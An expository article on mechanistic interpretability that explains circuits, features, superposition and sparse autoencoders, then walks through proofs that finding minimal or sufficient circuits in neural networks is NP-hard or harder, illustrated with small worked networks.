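# Computational hardness and non-uniqueness in finding neural network circuits and features

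## What does it mean to find a network's circuits and features?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computations inside it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast it with behavioural study, which treats the network as a black box and looks only at which outputs follow which inputs. Researchers mostly look for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, and for features, the properties of the input that a network represents (that a text is in French, say). Some have hoped to list every feature a model has. Two obstacles are that many exact versions of the search for circuits are computationally hard, and that the circuits and features practical methods return are often not the only ones that fit the evidence. Both claims depend heavily on definitions,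 most of which can be stated using a very small network.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

The simplest network in common use is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. It is a stack of layers, each layer is a row of neurons, and each neuron takes a numerical value, its activation, that depends on the input. To compute its activation a neuron multiplies every activation in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function. The usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For a whole layer at once:

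$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i h_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

Training adjusts the weights $W_i$ and biases $b_i$. The $d$ activations of a layer form a vector in a $d$-dimensional activation space. Much of what follows concerns directions in that space.

Transformers, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain MLPs but arrange them differently. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer reads these vectors, computes something and adds the result back. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention modules, which consist of several attention heads working in parallel, move information between positions, and MLP blocks transform it at each position separately. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, and one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation,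 then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, so one can split the stream's value at any layer into their individual contributions. Many studies of language models therefore look for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, but most of the theory treats each MLP neuron as a unit.

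### Circuits, on a network of three neurons

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and three hidden neurons:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \quad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \quad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The output is 1 if $A + B + 2C \ge 2$, and 0 otherwise.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $A+B+2C$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
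| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

So the network computes AND. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections among them, that someone proposes as the part producing a behaviour. If we always keep the inputs and the output, this network has eight candidate circuits, one for each subset of its three neurons.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) calls a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when it runs alone. The circuit is locally sufficient if this holds for a given set of inputs and globally sufficient if it holds for every possible input. Neuron $A$ alone always gives output 0, because its activation never reaches 2, so it agrees with the full network on all four inputs except (1, 1). Anyone who tested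 it only on the other three would see no errors and could mistake local sufficiency for global sufficiency.

Neuron $C$ alone is globally sufficient, since $2C$ reaches 2 exactly when both inputs are 1. $A$ and $B$ together are also globally sufficient. The circuit $\{C\}$ is minimum, meaning no sufficient circuit has fewer neurons. The circuit $\{A, B\}$ is larger but still minimal, meaning no part of it is sufficient on its own. Adolfi and colleagues add a weaker notion, the quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and has at least one known neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour. The pair $\{A, C\}$ is quasi-minimal because removing $C$ breaks the behaviour, but it is not minimal because $A$ is unnecessary.

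Researchers find out which components matter by intervening on the network as it runs. One such intervention, ablation, removes a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its mean over many inputs. On input (1, 1), zeroing either $A$ or $B$ alone lowers the sum from 4 to 3, and zeroing $C$ alone lowers it to 2, but the output stays at 1 each time. Zeroing $C$ together with either $A$ or $B$ changes the output to 0, so a researcher who ablated only one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the three matters.

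Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it takes on another input. On input (1, 0), the network outputs 0. Giving $C$ the activation it has on (1, 1) raises the sum to 3 and flips the output. Patching $B$ in the same way also flips it. So patching picks out $B$ and $C$, while single ablations picked out nothing in the same network. The two methods disagree because they measure the effects of different changes, and Adolfi and colleagues treat them as separate computational problems for this reason. They also repeat a common criticism of zero-ablation, that zero is an arbitrary value the neuron may never take when the network runs normally.

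A sufficient circuit does not by itself explain how a network works. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) object that many studies locate components with a causal effect but never work out what operation those components perform. In the toy network, the circuits $\{C\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ both reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, but they give different accounts of how it works. In $\{C\}$, a hidden neuron computes AND and the output neuron passes the answer on, whereas in $\{A, B\}$ the hidden neurons only copy the inputs and the output neuron computes AND.

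### Features and superposition

In language models, it seems to be rare for a neuron to stand for just one recognisable thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for the name of a city or a person in one context, a date format in another, and a piece of program code in a third. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they have largely moved from single neurons to directions in activation space as the units of representation.

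On this view a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction. If features $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and have directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the activation vector is approximately $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \cdots$. The definition of a feature is unsettled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions, found fault with each, and used the third, which they admit is slightly circular: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wanted a definition under which "cat" and "car" are features and "cat plus car" is a mixture of them. Much of the difficulty in finding features is in telling features from such mixtures.

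The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A $d$-dimensional space can hold at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent from 80% of inputs), it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

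Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, a readout along either neighbouring direction gives about 0.31, and a readout along either of the two far directions gives about −0.81. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a small negative bias can remove the 0.31s, so the network can recover a single active feature cleanly. When several features are active at once, the errors add up, so this kind of storage is useful only if that seldom happens.

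A layer in superposition must have polysemantic neurons, because five directions cannot all lie along two axes. But finding polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, they can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Barez and colleagues regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that nobody has yet established.

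A further difficulty is that the coordinate axes of the residual stream don't help to identify feature directions. In the hidden layer of an MLP, ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which can encourage features to line up with the neuron axes. The residual stream has no similar operation. Elhage and colleagues explain, for word embeddings, that one can apply an invertible linear map to such a representation and undo it in the weights that follow. The resulting model behaves identically but has entirely different axes.

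### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool for that search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that a researcher trains on activations collected from the first. It has two parts. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write them as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

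The encoder takes an activation vector $h$ with $d$ entries and produces a much longer vector $z$ with $F$ entries, which are nonnegative and mostly zero. The decoder rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Each of the $F$ learned units is called a latent. Each latent has a column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt vector, and these columns form the dictionary. Many papers call the latents "features", which assumes that these units of the SAE correspond to features of the model, but they may or may not.

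Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

Here $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the latents' activations, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly that sum is penalised. The sum is a substitute for the number of active latents, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly because its slope is zero almost everywhere. An SAE could lower the penalty by making every activation tiny and every decoder column long, so researchers usually hold the columns at length 1. Even then, the penalty pushes activations below their proper values, an effect known as shrinkage.

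A TopK SAE avoids both the penalty and the shrinkage. It computes $W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ as before, keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. At most $k$ latents are therefore active for any input, and training only has to minimise the reconstruction error. The main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues uses $k = 64$ and a dictionary of 16,384 latents on activations from the language model GPT-2.

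Why should sparsity lead to the right decomposition? Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example with colours. Represent red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120° apart:

$$w_r = (1, 0), \quad w_g = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_b = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue maps to the point $(\tfrac13, 0)$. So does a salmon pink with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because the three directions sum to zero and adding equal amounts of all three doesn't move the point. Allowing at most two active colours removes the ambiguity, since one colour must then be absent, which fixes how much of the common amount to subtract. An SAE with these three directions as its dictionary would also represent the point as dark red.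 Dark red and salmon both reconstruct the point exactly, but the penalty is $\tfrac13$ for dark red and $\tfrac73$ for salmon.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would choose a "dark red" feature even if the model's true feature were "salmon", because its loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, but not whether its features match those the model represents. To find the correct features, the SAE relies on the assumption that they are sparse, and it doesn't detect when that assumption fails.

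### What NP-hard means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Suppose a party has 200 guests and the question is whether there are 20 who all know one another (the clique problem). If someone names the 20, checking takes 190 questions, one for each pair. Someone searching by trial has more than $10^{27}$ groups of 20 to go through. Everything in P is also in NP, and nearly all computer scientists believe that NP is larger, though nobody has proved it.

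A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns every case of X into a case of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y would then also give a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, in which case no polynomial-time algorithm solves all its cases unless P = NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem to it. The direction is easy to get backwards. To prove that a circuit search is hard, one reduces clique to circuit search by building, for every possible party, a network whose small circuits correspond to groups of mutual acquaintances.

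NP-hardness is a worst-case property, so an NP-hard problem can still have an algorithm that is fast on nearly every case that comes up in practice. For example, the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, is NP-hard, but programs for solving it work reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because so little is known about the structure of circuit-search problems, and this analysis shows which of them could be solved without further assumptions about the network. That is a fair reason to start with worst-case analysis, but it leaves open whether trained networks resemble the networks in the proofs.

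### Computing an answer and having only one

Suppose someone weighs a parcel many times on a slightly unreliable scale and wants to know the weight of the contents, $a$, and of the box, $b$. The readings scatter around $a + b$. Taking more readings can determine the sum as precisely as one likes, but not $a$ and $b$ separately, because any other pair with the same sum would make the same readings equally probable. Statisticians say that $a$ and $b$ are not identifiable. Weighing the empty box once, precisely, would make them identifiable.

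Identifiability is the property that the evidence and the stated criteria single out one answer, up to harmless changes. For SAEs, Barez and colleagues put it this way. Suppose the activations really come from a dictionary $D^*$ and sparse strengths $z^*$, with a little noise:

$$h = D^* z^* + \epsilon.$$

The SAE is identifiable if training recovers $D^*$ and $z^*$, apart from the order and scale of the features. In the colour example, we knew the three directions and had to find only the amounts, but in practice the directions are unknown too. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the random seed. If two seeds lead to different dictionaries that rebuild the activations equally well, the loss gives no reason to prefer either one.

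How hard an answer is to compute is independent of whether it is unique. The prime factors of a whole number are unique apart from their order, yet nobody has published an algorithm that finds them in polynomial time on an ordinary computer (though nobody has proved that factoring is NP-hard either). In the three-neuron network, a circuit is easy to find but not unique. On input (1, 1), the procedure starts with all three neurons and deletes them one at a time, putting a neuron back if its removal changes the output. This takes only three tests, but the result depends on the order. Testing in the order $A$, $B$, $C$ leaves $\{C\}$, while the order $C$, $A$, $B$ leaves $\{A, B\}$.

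A faster computer would help with the factoring but not with choosing between the two circuits, which requires a further criterion. For instance, requiring the circuit to be as small as possible selects $\{C\}$. Applying such a criterion can take a lot of computation. Adolfi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input in any MLP, but they prove that finding a sufficient circuit within a set size limit is NP-hard.

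## Why is finding the smallest circuit for a behaviour NP-hard?

Adolfi and colleagues prove the hardness of a problem they call the bounded local sufficient circuit problem. Given an MLP $M$, an input $x$ and a whole number $u$, the task is to find a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ neurons for which $C(x) = M(x)$, or report that there is none. "Bounded" refers to the limit $u$, without which the whole network would always be a correct answer. The input and output neurons always belong to the circuit and count towards the limit. Hidden neurons use ReLU, and the output neuron gives 1 if its total is positive and 0 otherwise.

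A fast algorithm for finding the smallest circuit would also solve the bounded problem, since one could compare that circuit's size with $u$. So if the bounded problem is NP-hard, finding the smallest circuit is too.

### Turning a party into a network

The proof is a reduction from clique, the question whether a party includes $k$ guests who all know one another. For any party, Adolfi and colleagues build a network with four layers. The first is a single input neuron, which receives the input 1. The second has one neuron for each guest, the third has one neuron for each pair of guests who know each other, and the fourth is the output neuron. The input neuron feeds every guest neuron, each guest neuron feeds the neurons of the pairs that include that guest, and every pair neuron feeds the output. All of these weights are 1, and all other weights are 0. The input and guest neurons have bias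 0, the pair neurons have bias −1, and the output neuron has bias

$$-\left(\frac{k(k-1)}{2} - 1\right).$$

The size limit is

$$u = \frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2,$$

which allows one neuron for each pair in a group of $k$, one for each member of the group, and the input and output neurons.

For $k = 3$, the output bias is −2 and the limit is 8. In an example party of four, A, B and C all know one another, and D knows only C. Four pairs know each other, so the network has 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 neurons.

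| Layer | Bias | Whole network, 10 neurons | Triangle's circuit, 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guests A, B, C, D | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, absent |
| Pairs AB, AC, BC, CD | −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, absent |
| Output | −2 | 4 − 2 = 2, so 1 | 3 − 2 = 1, so 1 |

A pair neuron is an AND gate, like neuron $C$ in the three-neuron network of the previous section. Its total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when both of its guests are in the circuit, and 0 when only one is. The output neuron is active only if at least three pair neurons are active, because 3 − 2 is positive and 2 − 2 is not. Three pairs involve at least three guests, so a sufficient circuit has at least 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons, and the triangle's circuit has exactly 8.

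Now suppose the four guests form a ring, where the pairs who know each other are AB, BC, CD and DA. The network again has 10 neurons and outputs 1. But any three of these pairs involve all four guests, so the smallest sufficient circuit has 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 neurons. Leaving out guest A would reduce both AB and DA to 1 − 1 = 0, and the output would be 2 − 2 = 0. With a limit of 8, the answer is therefore no, which is also the right answer about the party, since no three of these guests all know one another.

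The general proof works the same way. If $k$ guests all know one another, their neurons, the neurons for their pairs, and the input and output neurons form a sufficient circuit of exactly $u$ neurons. Conversely, a sufficient circuit must contain at least $k(k-1)/2$ active pair neurons, along with the neurons for both guests in each pair. Fewer than $k$ guests cannot form that many pairs, so the circuit has at least $k$ guest neurons. The limit of $u$ neurons leaves room for no more, so the circuit has exactly $k$ guests and $k(k-1)/2$ pairs among them. Every two of these guests therefore know each other.

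If 3,000 pairs of guests at the party of 200 know each other, the network for a group of 20 has 3,202 neurons and an output bias of −189, and the circuit is limited to 212 neurons. Because the network is quick to build and clique is NP-hard, the circuit problem is NP-hard too. It is also in NP, because we can check a proposed circuit quickly by counting its neurons and running it once on $x$. Being both in NP and NP-hard, the problem is NP-complete.

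The search is hard because the value of keeping one neuron depends on which others are kept. This is true even in the triangle party's network, where all weights are 0 or 1 and each neuron's role is easy to describe. If the one-at-a-time deletion procedure from the previous section deletes guest D or the pair CD first, it ends with the 8-neuron circuit. If it deletes AB, AC or BC first, the circuit then needs all three remaining pairs and all four guests, so the procedure ends with a 9-neuron circuit that is minimal but not minimum. Adolfi and colleagues also point out that the difficulty doesn't depend on the particular input. Their proofs still work, for continuous inputs too, if the input neurons have zero weights and suitable biases, so that the network ignores its input.

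### One circuit for every input

Written with quantifiers, the local problem and its global version look similar:

$$\text{local: } \exists C:\; C(x) = M(x) \qquad\qquad \text{global: } \exists C\;\, \forall x:\; C(x) = M(x)$$

In both versions, $C$ ranges over circuits within the size limit. In the local version, $x$ is fixed, so one run shows whether a proposed circuit works. In the global version, a network with 100 binary input variables has more than $10^{30}$ possible inputs to check. A single input on which the circuit differs from the network proves the circuit wrong, but no known type of proof is short for every correct circuit.

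The class $\Sigma_2^p$ consists of problems of the form "there is a $y$ such that for all $z$ …", where $y$ and $z$ have polynomial length and the final condition is quick to check. It contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which means it is in this class and at least as hard as every other problem there.

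The clique network is not enough to prove this, because it has one binary input and a global check on it takes only two runs. The stronger proof starts from a problem about formulas that are always true. For example, "$p$ or not $p$ or $q$" holds whatever $p$ and $q$ are, and it still does if the term $q$ is dropped. In general, the formula consists of terms joined by "or", where each term is an "and" of three variables or negated variables. The problem is to decide whether some selection of at most $k$ terms is still always true. This problem is known to be $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. Anyone who proposes a selection still has to show that it holds under every assignment.

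Adolfi and colleagues build a network with two neurons for each term and three for each variable, plus an output neuron and a control neuron. The network outputs 1 on every input. The output is 1 only when the control neuron is active, and the control neuron is active on every input only if all the variable neurons are present. A sufficient circuit must therefore keep all the variable neurons, so the only choice is which terms to keep. With $n$ variables, a circuit of $3n + 2k + 2$ neurons is globally sufficient exactly when its $k$ terms form a formula that is always true.

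The difference between NP-complete and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete matters in practice because one can translate any NP-complete problem into a satisfiability problem of moderate size and give it to an existing solver. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this for local circuits. A $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem has no such translation unless NP equals $\Sigma_2^p$. One could still use a solver repeatedly, alternating between finding a circuit that passes all tests so far and searching for an input on which that circuit fails, but the number of rounds may grow exponentially.

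Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between local and global partly explains "interpretability illusions", where a circuit matches a model on a test set but fails elsewhere. Any finite test set could produce such failures even if the search were easy, so complexity cannot be the whole explanation. But it does explain why nobody should expect a general, efficient procedure for ruling them out.

### Ablation, patching and the rest

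People also look for properties other than sufficiency in a circuit. The table gives Adolfi and colleagues' results for the hard queries. In all but the last two rows, the question is whether a suitable set of neurons exists, with at most $k$ neurons unless otherwise noted. In the last column, "excluded" means that they rule out all five kinds of approximation described below, and "open" marks what they leave unsettled.

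| Query | What the neurons must do | On a given input | On every input | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Give the network's output when run alone | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | Excluded |
| Minimal sufficient circuit | The same, with no sufficient part | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | Open |
| Minimal sufficient circuit of any size | The same, without the limit $k$ | Open | Open | Not applicable |
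| Ablation | Change the output when removed | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | Excluded |
| Clamping | Change the output when held at a fixed value | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | Excluded |
| Patching | Give another input's output when patched from that input | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | Excluded |
| Necessary circuit | Share a neuron with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | Excluded |
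| Robustness | Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a region? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in $\Pi_2^p$ | Open |
| Counting | How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard | Not applicable |

A problem described as "NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$" is at least as hard as every problem in NP and no harder than the global sufficient circuit problem, but its exact complexity is unknown. Adolfi and colleagues conjecture that the global version of each problem is harder than the local one.

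Finding the smallest set of neurons to ablate is also hard, even though one only has to break a behaviour, not isolate it. The proof adds a suppressor neuron for each guest to the clique network. Each guest neuron now receives weight 1 from one active neuron and weight −2 from its suppressor, which is also active, so its total is −1 and ReLU makes it 0. All the guests are silent and the network outputs 0. Ablating a guest's suppressor lets that guest's neuron fire, and the rest of the network works as before. At the triangle party with $k = 3$, removing the suppressors of A, B and C changes the output to 1, but removing any one or two neurons does not change it. In the ring, no three removals change the output. Clamping is hard for a similar reason. The proof uses an even simpler network with one hidden layer, where the guests are silent input neurons and one has to choose which $k$ of them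 to hold at 1.

The proof for patching uses a different question about parties: are there $k$ guests such that everyone else knows at least one of them? Graph theorists call such a group a dominating set. The network has one hidden neuron per guest and outputs 1 exactly when every guest either has an inactive neuron or knows someone who does. The output is 0 on the all-ones input, where every guest neuron is active, and 1 on the all-zeros input. During a run on the all-ones input, patching in a guest neuron's value from the all-zeros input makes that neuron inactive, so the smallest set of patches that changes the output to 1 corresponds to the smallest dominating set.

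A necessary circuit must share at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, not counting the input and output neurons, which belong to all of them. In the three-neuron network of the previous section, $\{C\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ are both sufficient, so a necessary circuit needs $C$ and one of the other two. Even for a single input, checking a proposed answer involves all the sufficient circuits, of which there may be exponentially many. This is why the table places the local version only in $\Sigma_2^p$ and not in NP.

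The robustness question is whether a network's output stays the same whichever neurons are removed from a region, up to a given number. On input (1, 1), for example, the three-neuron network is robust to one removal but not to two. A set of neurons whose removal changes the output is a short proof of a "no" answer. Problems with short proofs of "no" form the class coNP, and $\Pi_2^p$ is related to $\Sigma_2^p$ as coNP is to NP. If the region is the whole network, the robustness question is the opposite of the ablation question, so a proof that one is hard also shows that the other is hard.

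### The open row, and why deletion does not close it

In the clique network, no sufficient circuit is smaller than the size limit, so any sufficient circuit that meets the limit is minimal. The reduction therefore also proves that the problem in the second row is hard. The problem in the third row, where a minimal circuit of any size will do, is still open. This is perhaps surprising, since deleting neurons one at a time until no more can be removed might seem to produce such a circuit.

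Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example of what goes wrong. Their network combines six components by exclusive or (XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of its arguments are 1):

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The repeated components cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ also gives $x_2$, and removing any one of its components breaks it. But $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel each other, so removing both leaves a smaller sufficient circuit, $\{v_1\}$, which deleting one component at a time would not find. Such deletion works on the clique network because its connection weights are never negative, so adding a neuron can never lower the output. Trained networks also have negative weights, so this argument does not apply to them.

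The same example raises a doubt about the second row. The reduction shows that the problem is NP-hard. For it to be NP-complete, there must also be a quick way to check that no smaller part of a proposed circuit is sufficient, and testing single deletions does not provide one. In their counting proofs, Adolfi and colleagues state that an algorithm verifies minimality but don't explain how it does so.

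Polynomial-time algorithms can find quasi-minimal circuits, quasi-minimal patches and neurons that respond selectively to a concept when the property only has to hold for given inputs. It is still unknown whether any of the three can be found in polynomial time when the property has to hold for every input.

### Counting circuits

If a network had a great many small sufficient circuits, a crude search might find one, so it would help to know how many there are. The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP-type problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of the hardest problems in #P would also give polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP and $\Sigma_2^p$.

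The clique reduction also shows that counting the sufficient circuits within the size limit is as hard as counting cliques, which is #P-complete. Each group of $k$ mutual acquaintances corresponds to exactly one such circuit, and each such circuit to one group. The triangle party has one such circuit. If all four guests knew one another, there would be four triangles and therefore four circuits of 8 neurons.

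Adolfi and colleagues also prove, by a reduction from a related graph problem, that counting the minimal circuits of any size on a given input is #P-complete. The complexity of finding one such circuit remains an open question.

### Would a shallow network be easier?

NP-hardness alone doesn't show which aspect of the input makes the running time grow so fast. If it were the number of layers, for example, the growth would be tolerable, because networks don't have many layers.

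Parameterized complexity studies this. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to a parameter $p$ if some algorithm solves it in time

$$f(p) \cdot n^c,$$

where $n$ is the size of the input, $c$ is a constant and $f$ can be any computable function, however fast it grows. The exponent on $n$ must not depend on $p$. With $p = 20$ and $n = 10^6$, a running time of $2^p \cdot n$ is about $10^{12}$ steps, which a computer can manage. A running time of $n^p$ is $10^{120}$ steps, which no computer will ever manage. W[1]-hard problems are to fixed-parameter tractable ones roughly what NP-hard problems are to P: no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable unless two classes that researchers believe to be different, FPT and W[1], are the same. Clique is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the size $k$ of the group.

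However many guests the party has, the network in the reduction has four layers (two of them hidden), one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight larger than 1. The sizes of the output bias and the circuit depend only on $k$. Suppose an algorithm found circuits in time $f(p) \cdot n^c$, where $p$ combined all of these quantities. Running it on the clique networks would solve clique in time $g(k) \cdot n^c$ for some function $g$, so clique would be fixed-parameter tractable. The sufficient circuit problem is therefore W[1]-hard even when depth, number of inputs and outputs, weights, biases and circuit size are all small at once.

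Restricting the problem to shallow networks does not make it easier, because the hard cases are already shallow. Knowing that the circuit is tiny does not help either. A network of a million neurons has more than $10^{53}$ subsets of ten neurons. A cleverer method may avoid checking most of them, but the exponent on the network's size in its running time must in general grow with the size of the circuit.

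The width of the network does grow with the party, since the third layer has a neuron for every acquainted pair. If depth and width are both small, the network is small enough to try every subset of its neurons. Adolfi and colleagues count this as fixed-parameter tractable, which fits the definition, but trying every subset is impractical for real networks. A single layer of 3,000 neurons has $2^{3000}$ subsets, a number with about 900 digits.

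Most of the other queries are similarly hard. Ablation and necessary circuits stay W[1]-hard in networks of bounded depth with few inputs and outputs, and clamping stays W[1]-hard when depth is small but the number of inputs may grow. Patching is W[2]-hard, so it is at least as difficult. The most useful exception is robustness on a given input. Checking whether a behaviour survives every combination of ablations within a region of 20 neurons takes about a million runs, one for each combination. Getting the same guarantee for all inputs by this method also requires the number of input neurons to be small, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether that condition is necessary.

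### What approximation could and could not save

In practice, a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one would do, as would an algorithm that is occasionally wrong. Adolfi and colleagues consider five ways to relax the requirement of always finding the smallest circuit.

Two kinds of approximation allow a circuit somewhat larger than the minimum. An additive approximation guarantees that the circuit exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed number of neurons, such as ten, whatever the size of the network. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) lets the user choose any percentage above zero, however small, and guarantees a circuit within that percentage of the minimum size. Its running time is polynomial for any fixed percentage but may rise steeply as the percentage shrinks.

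The other three concern reliability. The algorithm may always be fast but wrong on a small number of cases; always be fast, and right with high probability on each case; or always be right, and fast with high probability. Adolfi and colleagues rule out all five for sufficient circuits, necessary circuits, ablation, clamping and patching, under the usual assumptions about complexity classes.

These results do not rule out every kind of approximation. In results of this type, "a small number of cases" normally means a number that grows no faster than a polynomial while the number of possible cases grows exponentially, so they do not rule out an algorithm that fails on one network in a hundred. Ruling out a PTAS also leaves open the possibility of an algorithm whose circuits are never more than, say, twice the minimum size.

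The proof against a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) for sufficient circuits cannot be extended to rule out approximation within a factor of two. It builds a network from the vertex cover problem, which can be described as finding the fewest party guests such that every pair who know each other includes at least one of them. For each such pair, the network has two neurons that every sufficient circuit must keep. If every guest knows somebody, the entire network is less than twice as large as its smallest sufficient circuit, so returning the whole network already gives an approximation within a factor of two. The proof also depends on the requirement that the neurons in a circuit connect end to end. Without it, a circuit could omit all the neurons that represent guests, because they are inactive on the given input.

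The results for ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits are stronger because the reductions preserve the size of the answer exactly. For example, a dominating set of five guests corresponds to a set of five ablated neurons. Finding a dominating set within any constant factor of the smallest is NP-hard, so the same is true of finding a set of neurons to ablate, even if the set is allowed to be a hundred times the minimum size.

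Adolfi and colleagues mark the approximation of robustness as open, but they prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the largest number of removals a network withstands to within a fixed additive error. The other four kinds of approximation remain open.

### Questions about inputs

Work on the complexity of circuit queries began with biological networks. Adolfi and colleagues credit Ramaswamy (2019) and Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) with analysing a few such queries, but they consider the general graphs used to model the networks too abstract to inform the search for circuits in artificial networks. A notion similar to quasi-minimality comes from Ramaswamy's work. The results described above, presented in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, followed Adolfi's 2023 doctoral dissertation and a 2024 paper with Vilas and Wareham for the Cognitive Science Society.

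By then, researchers had already studied which parts of the input, rather than of the network, account for a decision. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues used questions of this sort to compare MLPs with simpler models. In 2024, Bassan, Amir and Katz extended the comparison to explanations of a single decision and explanations that hold for every input. Adolfi and colleagues applied that distinction to circuits. They also assemble many of their networks from Barceló and colleagues' logic gates, which are made of ReLU neurons.

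The standard input query is to find a sufficient reason, which is a set of input entries that fixes the output whatever values the other entries take. If a network that decides on loans rejects an applicant, and would have rejected anyone with the same income and debts, then income and debts are a sufficient reason for the rejection. Finding a sufficient reason with at most $k$ entries is NP-hard for MLPs. Earlier proofs needed deeper networks, but Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

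Choosing entries of an input is hard for the same reason as choosing neurons, since the proof uses the clique reduction without its first layer. The guests are now the inputs, all set to 1, the pair neurons form the hidden layer, and the output neuron is unchanged. At the triangle party with $k = 3$, fixing A, B and C at 1 keeps three pair neurons active, so the output stays at 3 − 2 = 1 or more whatever D's value. In the ring, fixing any three guests at 1 and setting the fourth to 0 leaves only two pair neurons active. The output then falls to 0, so no three entries are a sufficient reason.

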